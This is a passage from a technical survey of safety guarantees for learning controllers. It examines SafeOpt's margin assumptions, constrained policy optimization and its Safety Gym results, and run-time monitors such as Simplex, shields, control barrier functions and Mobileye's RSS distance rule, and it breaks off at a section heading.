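5. It tries whichever of these has the widest gap between its limits, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

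Sui and colleagues proved that, with the right constants and bounded noise, every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a risk the user chooses. With the same probability, the program eventually gets close to the best setting it can reach safely, though it may never find a better one beyond an unsafe region. A popular variant drops the Lipschitz constant and accepts any setting whose own lower limit is above the threshold.

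### Drones and brain stimulation

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data, including 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cords of injured rats. A bad choice of electrodes for such stimulation is often painful. SafeOpt safely explored a large share of the options, while an ordinary Bayesian optimizer soon chose unsafe ones.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reported the first test on a real robot. A small four-rotor drone had to move 1 metre sideways, and the program tuned the two numbers that determined how the drone reacted to its position and speed. Some of the 10,000 combinations would certainly have crashed it. Starting from a stable but poor controller, the program found a smooth, fast one within 30 trials, none of which fell below the performance threshold. An ordinary optimizer would have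 begun with an unstable controller. The threshold did not cover crashes directly, but Berkenkamp and colleagues reasoned that an unstable drone would score very badly.

Researchers have since applied such methods to deep brain stimulation, according to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. Safety during the search matters because slightly too much current in the wrong place can trigger a seizure (*Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*). *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists other uses on electric drives, a balancing pendulum and legged robots.

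### The margin that the theorem requires

The theorem holds only if β is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true performance stays between the lower and upper limits at every setting throughout the run. The 2015 formula for β has such large constants that, at a risk of 1 per cent, it requires a margin of more than 300 standard deviations by the tenth trial, even if the formula's measure of how much the trials can reveal about f is as low as 1.

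Fiedler and colleagues use a much tighter formula, which follows from a doctoral thesis of 2013:

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln D + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here R limits the noise, λ is the model's noise variance, and the program calculates D from the kernel and the settings tried so far. B is an upper limit on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm of f, which measures how sharply f varies relative to the kernel. With the bell-shaped kernel, a function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at a distant one has a norm of at least 1.4. If the two settings are a quarter of a length scale apart, the norm is at least 8.

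Suppose B = 2.8, R = λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and ln D = 15. Then

β = 2.8 + 0.1 × √(15 + 9.2) ≈ 3.3

If an untried setting has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.3, and the threshold is 0.2, the valid β gives a lower limit of 1.0 − 3.3 × 0.3 = 0.01, so the program rejects the setting. With β = 2, the lower limit is 0.4, so the program tries the setting. The setting may well be safe, but the theorem no longer limits the risk.

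### Rules of thumb in place of the proved margin

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb for β, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. They infer that the experiments in the original SafeOpt paper did so too. They suggest that the older formulas put users off because they had large constants or were difficult to evaluate.

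To test the rule β = 2, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function they simulated 10,000 sets of measurements, and in 27 per cent of the sets, on average, the function went outside the limits somewhere. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function with different versions of the margin. The valid margins were meant to keep the risk of any unsafe trial in a run to 1 per cent.

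| Margin | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |

With the correct norm, the theorem's guarantee held in all one million runs. But the margin was so wide that the program could not start exploring in three out of ten runs, so users have a practical reason to prefer a narrower margin.

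These violation rates do not carry over directly to real machines. The norm was 10, so the valid β was always above 10, and the rule of thumb gave less than a fifth of the required margin. A machine whose performance changes more gradually would need a smaller margin.

The published hardware experiments suggest that these methods have been mostly safe in practice, though without proof. Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2 on their drone and had no unsafe trials. They also chose a short length scale, which makes the uncertainty grow quickly away from tried settings and so keeps the program cautious even with a small β. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* accepts that the rules of thumb often void the guarantees but says they may still produce usefully "cautious" behaviour. The review mentions one team, Wischnewski and colleagues, who in 2019 reported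 safety violations caused by setting up the Gaussian process wrongly.

This record is weak evidence of safety, however. Even if the drone's 30 trials had been independent, 30 successes would be compatible with a failure risk of nearly 10 per cent per trial. That may be acceptable for a cheap drone, but not for a patient with electrodes in the brain. An engineer also can't safely find a good β by experiment, because discovering that β is too small would require the unsafe trials that SafeOpt is supposed to prevent.

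### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

The valid formula requires a number for B, the upper limit on the RKHS norm, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers cannot derive one from what they know about a machine. Mathematicians can express this norm in many ways, and for some kernels it acts as a kind of energy that grows when a function oscillates rapidly. But Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which someone has turned ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit on it.

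Measurements cannot establish an upper limit on the norm either, because they give only a lower limit, as they do for a Lipschitz constant. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) calculates this lower limit as the norm of the smoothest function that fits a set of exact measurements.

Choosing a very large B to be safe does not work well, because the program then tends to get stuck, as it did in most runs with B = 20. Engineers also have no way to tell which values are large. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how extreme the norm can be with a system that multiplies its error by a constant at every step. If the constant is 0.9999, the error slowly dies away, but at 1.0001 it grows to about 22,000 times its original size after 100,000 steps. If performance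 depends on the final error, a tiny change in the constant at the boundary between safe and unsafe settings produces an enormous change in f.

Besides relying on B, the theorem assumes that the kernel suits the function. When Fiedler and colleagues made the kernel's length scale four times too long, unsafe trials occurred even though they used the valid formula for β.

### A Lipschitz constant instead of a norm

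Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), which does not use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. If a trial returns the measurement y, the noise is at most E and the Lipschitz constant is L, then performance at a distance d from that trial is at least

y − E − L × d

The first subtraction allows for the noise, and the second for the steepest possible fall in performance. With y = 0.9, E = 0.1, L = 5 and a threshold of 0.2, every setting within 0.12 of the trial is safe. This guarantee holds with certainty, not just high probability. The Gaussian process only determines which safe setting to try, so the user can adjust β without affecting safety.

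On the same 100 test functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials and failed to get started in only 0.018 per cent of runs. It also found better settings, which on average reached 91 per cent of the way from the threshold to the true maximum, compared with 82 per cent for SafeOpt with the correct norm. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated the Lipschitz constant from the test functions and added 10 per cent, which nobody can do for a machine whose function is unknown.

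A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than an RKHS norm. It limits how much performance can change when a setting moves by one unit, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest estimating it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the constant and the noise limit are usually unknown too. Their objection is strongest near the edge of stability, where a jump like the one from 0.9999 to 1.0001 makes the Lipschitz constant enormous as well. LoSBO therefore suits machines whose response an engineer can bound in advance. For other machines, the user has to guess the Lipschitz constant instead of the RKHS norm.

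### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO still uses a bound B on the RKHS norm but estimates it during the run. It generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates their norms, and sets B to the average plus a margin for sampling error. This works if the true function's norm is no larger than the average norm of all the functions PACSBO could generate.

In 2025, the same group, Tokmak and colleagues, replaced this assumption with another. They now assume that the true norm comes from the same random source as the norms of the 1,000 functions that their program generates. If so, B can be a value that few of the 1,000 norms exceed. In a test, the estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial functions, well within the guaranteed rate. They also used the method to tune the controller of a real pendulum, and all 30 trials were safe.

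Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that a real machine's performance function is not drawn from their random generator, so the new assumption amounts to a prior belief about the machine. With the values they used in their experiments, the theorem guarantees only about an 89 per cent probability of an entirely safe run.

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm on a firmer mathematical basis. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and extrapolate the norm's final value from how quickly the calculated values level off. This requires exact measurements, and every setting must be safe to try. Those conditions can hold when f is a slow computer calculation that engineers want to approximate, but not when each trial could crash a drone.

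Other recent extensions of SafeOpt still assume prior knowledge of the norm. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) assumes a known upper limit on it, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes the norm itself is known.

### Testing a policy on many possible machines

SafeOpt models only how well each setting performs. Other methods learn a model of how the machine moves, which helps when a policy has many parameters. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw many possible models of the machine from a Gaussian process and accept a policy only if it meets the safety limit by a margin in every one. If at least one model is close enough to the real machine, the policy also meets the limit on the real machine. The limit applies to the expected total cost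 of an attempt, as in the policy-gradient methods of the next section, so a single attempt may exceed it.

The theorem again assumes a known limit B on the RKHS norm, and the number of models it requires grows extremely fast with B. If a machine has one state variable and the accepted risk of having no model close enough is 1 per cent, the formula requires at least 400 models when B = 3 and more than 10²² when B = 10. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, so their users, too, rely on experience to choose a number that the proof specifies.

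They tested the approach on a real remote-controlled racing car driving around a pile of tyres. They replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, and trained the networks on recorded drives before the car began learning. Over three repetitions, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. A version that checked only the networks' average prediction had worse collisions while learning.

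## Reinforcement learning under cost constraints

SafeOpt tunes a few settings and aims to keep every trial safe. Researchers who train a neural-network policy, which has thousands of weights, usually settle for keeping the average amount of harm below a limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), published in 2017, came with a theorem bounding how far training could overshoot that limit. Two years later, CPO's first author helped test it on harder tasks, where it broke the limits far more than simple penalty methods with no such guarantee.

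### A limit on the average

A Markov decision process is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step. It is the usual setting for safe reinforcement learning, in which the learner maximizes reward subject to C(π) ≤ b. Written out in full, that limit is

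C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

Here E means the expected value, cₜ is the cost at step t, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. If γ = 0.99 and no cₜ exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A limit on average cost still permits rare disasters. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 moves per trip, each move in a forbidden area has a cost of 1, and the average total cost per trip (without discounting) must not exceed 25. The robot can meet this limit by spending 25 moves in the forbidden area on every trip, or by staying out of it for 39 trips and spending all of the fortieth inside, since 1,000/40 = 25. A lower limit makes disasters rarer but does not rule them out. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, a limit of 0.01 still allows one collision in every hundred trips.

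The simplest alternative to a cost limit is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but designers have no way to calculate the right penalty before training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred massive costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Before training, people can at least discuss what a limit on total cost would mean.

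### How CPO changes a policy

CPO improves a policy in small steps. At each step it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates the "advantage" of each action, which is how much the expected total changes if the robot takes that action once and then goes back to the current policy. It estimates one advantage for reward and another for cost. It then picks the new policy with the highest average reward advantage, subject to two conditions:

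C(old policy) + (average cost advantage)/(1 − γ) ≤ b

average divergence between old and new policy ≤ δ

The divergence measures how differently the two policies choose actions. If the limit is 25, the current cost is 20 and γ = 0.99, the average cost advantage can be at most 0.05.

The cost estimate has a weakness, because it averages over the states that the old policy visits. A robot that has just learned to run faster may reach parts of the room that the old policy never saw. The second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one so that this error stays small, and Achiam and colleagues proved how large it can get:

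C(new policy) ≤ b + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

In this formula, ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's action in any state. If ε is 1, then in some state the new policy's choice changes the expected future cost by the equivalent of one unsafe step.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. But the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 even if every step is unsafe, so the theorem rules out nothing. With a limit of 25, the bound only becomes informative when ε is below about 0.054, and an engineer can't confirm that by sampling because ε is a maximum over all states. Reducing δ also tightens the bound, but to cut the permitted excess to 5 with ε = 1, δ would have to be about 78,000 times smaller, which would make learning extremely slow.

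Achiam and colleagues knew about this trade-off. They also derived an update that penalizes any departure from the old policy and would keep every policy within the limit, provided the starting policy was. But when γ is close to 1, the penalty is so steep that the steps would be too small to be practical. CPO instead caps the departure at a fixed δ, which allows larger steps but can let a policy exceed the limit by a bounded amount.

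### From the theorem to the code

The theorem also assumes that the program solves the update exactly, which is impractical for a neural network. The actual code makes several approximations:

1. It replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations around the current weights, and the divergence with a quadratic one.
2. It solves the resulting equations approximately, because the exact solution would require inverting a huge matrix.
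3. It estimates every quantity from a limited number of episodes.
4. It shrinks the proposed step until the estimated cost meets the limit, although the true cost may not.
5. If no allowed step meets the limit, it ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces cost.

The last rule exists because approximation errors sometimes produce a policy that breaks the limit. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues also added a cost equal to a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state.

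CPO worked well in the paper's simulations. A point-shaped robot, a four-legged one and a simple humanoid learned to run in circles inside a safe zone, and all but the humanoid also learned to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, and nearly did so even without the extra cost. A rival method with an adjustable penalty usually met the limit in the end but exceeded it during training.

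### The Safety Gym study

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, used 18 tasks with constraints. Three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") each had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box, at two levels of difficulty. The layout changed at random in every episode, so a robot could not memorize a safe route. Each of the 1,000 steps in an episode added 1 to the robot's cost if it did anything unsafe, such as entering a hazard or hitting a fragile vase, and the average total cost per episode was not to exceed 25.

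Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard learning methods, PPO and TRPO, each with and without an adaptive penalty. The versions with the penalty, called Lagrangian, raise it while the cost is above the limit and lower it while the cost is below. They trained each method three times per task, for 10 million steps with the point and car and 100 million with Doggo. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO without the penalty scores 1.

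| Method | Reward | Excess over the limit after training | Unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with adaptive penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The adaptive penalty methods removed 97 to 98 per cent of the excess over the limit, and CPO removed 41 per cent. With Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did with no constraint. CPO earned more reward than the penalty methods, but largely by doing what the limit was supposed to prevent. The penalty methods, however, earned almost no reward with Doggo.

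Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder than the 2017 ones. Their comparison was somewhat unfair to CPO because they left out the extra cost that had served as its safety margin. They also tuned each method by hand and warned that the results might not show any method at its best. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large gap to tuning alone, and Achiam had no reason to make CPO look bad.

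The result does not contradict the theorem, because the code never solved the exact update and, with numbers like those above, the bound would allow any behaviour. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021), a doctoral thesis by CPO's first author, describes how Safety Gym exposed the method's limits and prompted a change of direction. The thesis then improves the adaptive penalty by making it respond to the size and trend of the current excess as well as to the accumulated total.

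### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer results are more favorable to methods related to CPO. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and compares seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs each. PPO with an adaptive penalty stayed within the cost limit on 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but had the highest reward of any safe policy on only two. The comparison did not include CPO itself. FOCOPS, which solves nearly the same problem as CPO in a simpler way, stayed within the limit on 20 combinations and had the highest safe reward on six. P3O, another method inspired by CPO, stayed within the limit on 17 and had the highest safe reward on eight.

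Such rankings are fragile. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error on a task's final score was about 40 per cent of the average with three training runs, the number used in the Safety Gym study, and 22 per cent with five. Averaging over 18 tasks makes the Safety Gym totals steadier. On one task, changing one setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. When the robots had to learn from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

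Staying just below a limit is also difficult. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most methods failed to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated around the limit. That comparison set the limit at 25, as did Safety Gym and CRAX. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of practical planning problems, also uses 25 as the largest violation allowed in a problem that counts as reasonably solved. Simulated robot tasks and planning problems differ so much that the shared figure of 25 is probably a convention and not a judgement about harm.

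### Limits on every state

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that a positive limit suits costs such as battery use or wear, but not catastrophes, which are never acceptable. It requires the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to be zero, which is the same as setting the limit b to zero because costs are never negative.

CPO works poorly when the cost limit is zero. Suppose a robot can earn a reward only by entering a kitchen, where one action is safe and another is not. As long as the robot sometimes chooses the unsafe action, CPO only reduces cost as fast as possible, which means keeping the robot out of the kitchen. The robot may then never learn the safe action. Wagner and colleagues' method requires only a set fraction of the greatest possible cost reduction at each step, so the robot can still learn the safe action. They proved that the method converges to zero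 cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost.

This theorem requires a finite number of states and exact updates. For the neural network version, the proof shows only that sufficiently small steps reduce the cost, and that the reward does not fall if reducing the cost doesn't conflict with raising the reward at that step. Neither result limits the harm done during training.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also replaces the total budget with a threshold for each step. Its theory assumes that rewards are never negative, but the paper tests the method on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and acknowledges that rewards there can be negative.

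Zhao and colleagues list methods that keep every step safe if the designer has the exact equations of motion, a car that obeys the bicycle model, or a simulator that faithfully copies the machine. One method is hard to apply to complicated machines because it needs equations of a particular form and a well-calibrated Gaussian process to model whatever the equations leave out. Other methods learn the cost function from experience, and their guarantees fail if the learned function is wrong. One of these had no violations after training on several difficult benchmarks, but a formal guarantee would require the cost function to be perfect, which Zhao and colleagues say is hard to prove. CPO needs no equations and could train a humanoid with 102 state variables, but its theorem gives a much weaker guarantee than these methods do when their assumptions hold.

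### Guarantees with a probability attached

Researchers without a model of the machine can instead estimate the risk by sampling. If 300 independent runs of a finished policy are all safe, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the risk per run is below 1 per cent, because a policy with a higher risk would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million safe runs.

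In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use sampled runs to map the region of states from which a policy is probably safe. They then train the policy further on states near the edge of that region, which an ordinary run might seldom reach. They explicitly assume that every starting state is safe, that the region calculated for a strict risk limit lies inside the region for a looser one, and that the runs sampled in training represent the runs in deployment. The last assumption is the most likely to fail. They call it trivial, although their introduction names a mismatch between training and deployment as one of the obstacles to safety.

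*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* surveys probabilistic bounds on reward rather than harm. It proposes a test for a similar assumption, that recorded data cover the situations a new policy would meet, and advises against deployment if they don't. But some of the bounds require Bellman completeness, which roughly means that the learner's formulas for long-term value can also express the result of planning one step further ahead. The survey acknowledges that this assumption can rarely be checked in practice.

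### Learning in simulation

CPO's theorem covers every policy during training, which matters most when a robot learns in the real world. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move there, because simulators struggle to reproduce human behaviour and other complex systems. But they ran their tests in simulation, as did Achiam and colleagues in 2017 and Tomilin and colleagues in 2026. Wagner and colleagues also assume that violations during training do no damage. Under those conditions only the finished policy matters, so a guarantee about each training step has little value. The adaptive penalties kept to the limit better than CPO in that setting, although no theorem supports them.

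A policy that meets its limit in a benchmark may still be unsafe in use. Achiam's thesis describes the hazards in Safety Gym as crude stand-ins for those in robotics, useful for judging a learning method but not a system meant for deployment. Achiam urges researchers to borrow from nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineering, where engineers identify a particular system's hazards and set safety requirements before deciding how to meet them. In Achiam's example, no constrained learning method can make a question-answering system medically reliable unless someone first assembles correct medical data and a way to score the answers.

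## Monitors that override an unsafe action

Engineers can leave a learned controller unproved and add a run-time monitor, a simple component that watches the controller and overrides it when a safety condition is about to fail. They then have to prove only that the monitor and its fallback are safe. The monitor with the best record pulls fighter jets out of dives and has saved 12 pilots by the US Air Force's count, but its developers seem to have relied on flight tests rather than a proof.

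### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes an unverified advanced controller and a baseline controller that engineers have certified in advance to keep the machine within a safe region. A decision module switches between them. At each check, it determines whether the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over at the next check, whatever the advanced controller does until then. If not, the module switches to the baseline controller immediately.

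Suppose a neural network runs the pump of the 100-litre tank from the first section and can set any flow up to 2 litres a second. A monitor reads the level every 5 seconds and shuts off the pump at 90 litres or more, as the original controller did. The same proof shows that the tank cannot overflow, and it does not depend on the network, which could have a billion weights or still be learning.

A monitor can make a system provably safe even when verifying its learned controller is infeasible. The proof for the monitor has to cover only how the machine moves and what the fallback does, while verifying the controller requires tracing every possible input through every layer of the network.

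In return, the monitor needs a correct reading of the state and a fallback that is safe from wherever it takes over. The LiDAR faults that crashed the verified racing car, for example, would also mislead a monitor using the same sensor. The tank has an easy fallback because the pump can simply stop, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. (Guards around language-model agents, covered in a later section, have the same two needs.)

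Certifying a fallback in advance can be difficult too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replaced this certification with checks during operation. In such designs, the computer keeps the latest trajectory it has calculated to be safe and can return to it at any time (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The fallback controller can then also be a neural network, because the computer checks each plan before relying on it. Mehmood and colleagues used this method to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s whose networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

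### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) applied a similar idea to programs that learn by trial and error. A shield checks each action before the learner carries it out, and allows it only if the learner can stay safe indefinitely from every state that could follow.

To find those states, a program starts with all the states that are safe at present. It removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until no more can be removed. Suppose a robot is moving towards a cliff on a grid. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one square per step, and it then moves at the resulting speed. If it is 5 squares from the edge at speed 2, speeding up to 3 would leave it 2 squares away. The slowest it could then go is 2, which would take it over the edge. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration.

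Alshiekh and colleagues found in their experiments that learners with shields did at least as well as those without, and usually learned better. They say the main drawback is that a shield needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The model's size is another limit, because the work of building a shield can grow exponentially with the number of states.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from the simulator in which the program learns. The demonstrations are still small grid worlds, including a slippery cliff above lava. The generated model matches the simulator, but a robot in a real building has no equivalent source from which to generate one.

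### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The monitor allows a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.) The closer the machine is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the limit it may not approach at all.

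For the tank, let h be the remaining space, 100 litres minus the level, and let α = 0.1 per second. The pump may then add at most 2 litres a second when the level is 80 litres, 1 at 90 and 0.1 at 99. The monitor slows the pump gradually, whereas a Simplex switch would shut it off at 90 litres. If the network's command exceeds the limit, the monitor substitutes the nearest flow that meets the condition.

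*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes applications to car safety systems and to a robot that walks across stepping stones. The hard part is finding a suitable barrier function h, because the machine must always have some command within its physical limits that satisfies the condition. A car 5 metres from a wall and heading for it at 20 metres a second cannot brake in time. The distance to the wall is therefore not a valid barrier function for a car unless the formula also accounts for speed.

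### No violations when the model is right

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to keep a learner from taking unsafe actions. A monitor can replace an unsafe action with a safe one, move it to the nearest safe action, or let the learner choose only from safe actions. They tested these methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with five versions of standard learning algorithms and ten training runs for each.

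None of the protected learners broke a safety limit, even during training. Unprotected learners broke limits on both tasks, and some violations continued after the learners' performance had stopped improving. Replacing unsafe actions gave the best average reward on the drone task. Adding a penalty whenever the monitor intervened improved the results further, because the learner then relied on the monitor less.

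The clean record was expected because Krasowski and colleagues calculated the safe states for disturbances within a fixed range, and the simulator drew its disturbances from that same range. Their experiment confirmed that the method and the code work, but it could not test whether a model accurately describes a real machine. They state that the model must cover everything relevant to safety and that these methods do not apply where no such model exists. Of the 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning in their survey, only a handful reported physical experiments.

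### Mobileye's rule for keeping a safe distance

On a road, the model also has to cover what other drivers might do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argued that test driving alone could not show a car was safe enough. Demonstrating a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

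They also ruled out a guarantee that a car would never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS is meant to guarantee that the car never causes one. It turns the legal duty of care into five rules:

1. Never run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in dangerously on other cars.
3. Do not force your way through just because you have right of way.
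4. Take extra care where you cannot see well.
5. Prevent any accident that you can, unless doing so would cause another.

The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at B or less. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero.

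Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Before it brakes, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and speeds up to 22 metres per second. It needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 80.7 metres to stop and the safe gap grows to 76.7 metres. A car that kept the original 56.5 metres would hit the stationary car in front at 11 metres per second, or about 25 miles per hour.

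When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within time ρ and then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. The proof works by induction. The gap is safe when the car sets off, and each time it becomes unsafe, this response either restores a safe gap or stops the car before a collision. The monitor only has to check the current gap, without predicting the traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of the rules for cars travelling one behind the other.

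Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and that the rear car cannot know how well the front car brakes. A larger B is safer, but with no limit on B the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which in the example would require a gap of 81.5 metres. They leave regulators to choose the values and suggest that these could differ for wet or icy roads.

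### Hills, bends and ice

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how well the formula fits real roads. They confirmed it for common situations but found collisions that it misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but they could collide before stopping if the rear car has better brakes.

For example, if the braking values are swapped so that the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe gap of 1.25 metres. But the rear car gains 3 metres on the front car during its one-second response and another 4.5 metres before their speeds match, so it needs at least 7.5 metres. The original proof is correct only because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, and the stated result omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for the missing case.

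Even the correct formula needs a value for braking, which depends on the road. On a 10 per cent downhill slope, gravity reduces the rear car's braking by about 1 metre per second squared, from 4 to 3. If the front car has already reached level ground, the safe gap rises from 56.5 to 76.7 metres. Bends also reduce braking because tyres use part of their grip to turn. At 20 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, turning takes 4 metres per second squared. Tyres that can provide 5 in total have √(5² − 4²) = 3 left for braking.

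The two cars may also have different grip on the same stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, they calculated a safe gap of about 40 metres if both have good grip and 695 metres if only the rear car is on ice.

A car that always assumed the worst would be useless, but if it assumes anything less, the theorem may not apply. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating range into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway" or "icy hill", each with its own limits and proof. The car would choose a region from its sensors, maps and weather data, and would, for example, become more cautious before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather. The proof holds whenever the car has chosen the right region. They acknowledge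 that uncertainty remains, but it is confined to the choice of region, which engineers can test separately.

Mobileye does not seem to have published a direct reply to the criticism. Weast, who contributed to it, worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye and funded the research. Ten months earlier, Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) had given a more general definition of a safe gap, which allows any pattern of braking and requires both cars to stop without colliding. This definition rules out collisions during braking, but applying it still requires knowing how hard each vehicle can brake.

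### A standard for the assumptions

Weast later chaired the working group for IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions behind such models. The standard, published by the engineering association IEEE (2022) in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a given set of situations. According to the working group's page (IEEE, *WG*), it does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document, 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding and checking values for the assumptions. The group has since completed an amendment to the standard, dated 2025.

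In 2019, Koopman and colleagues reported that Intel and Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet of automated cars. Mobileye's *innovation requires originality* lists the Chinese technology company Baidu and the car-parts maker Valeo among those that signed up to the model. But as of 2026, no figures seem to have been published on how often RSS overrides a car's planned action or how many collisions have occurred despite it. Without such figures, nobody outside these companies can tell how often the model's assumptions hold in traffic.

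### The jet that pulls itself up

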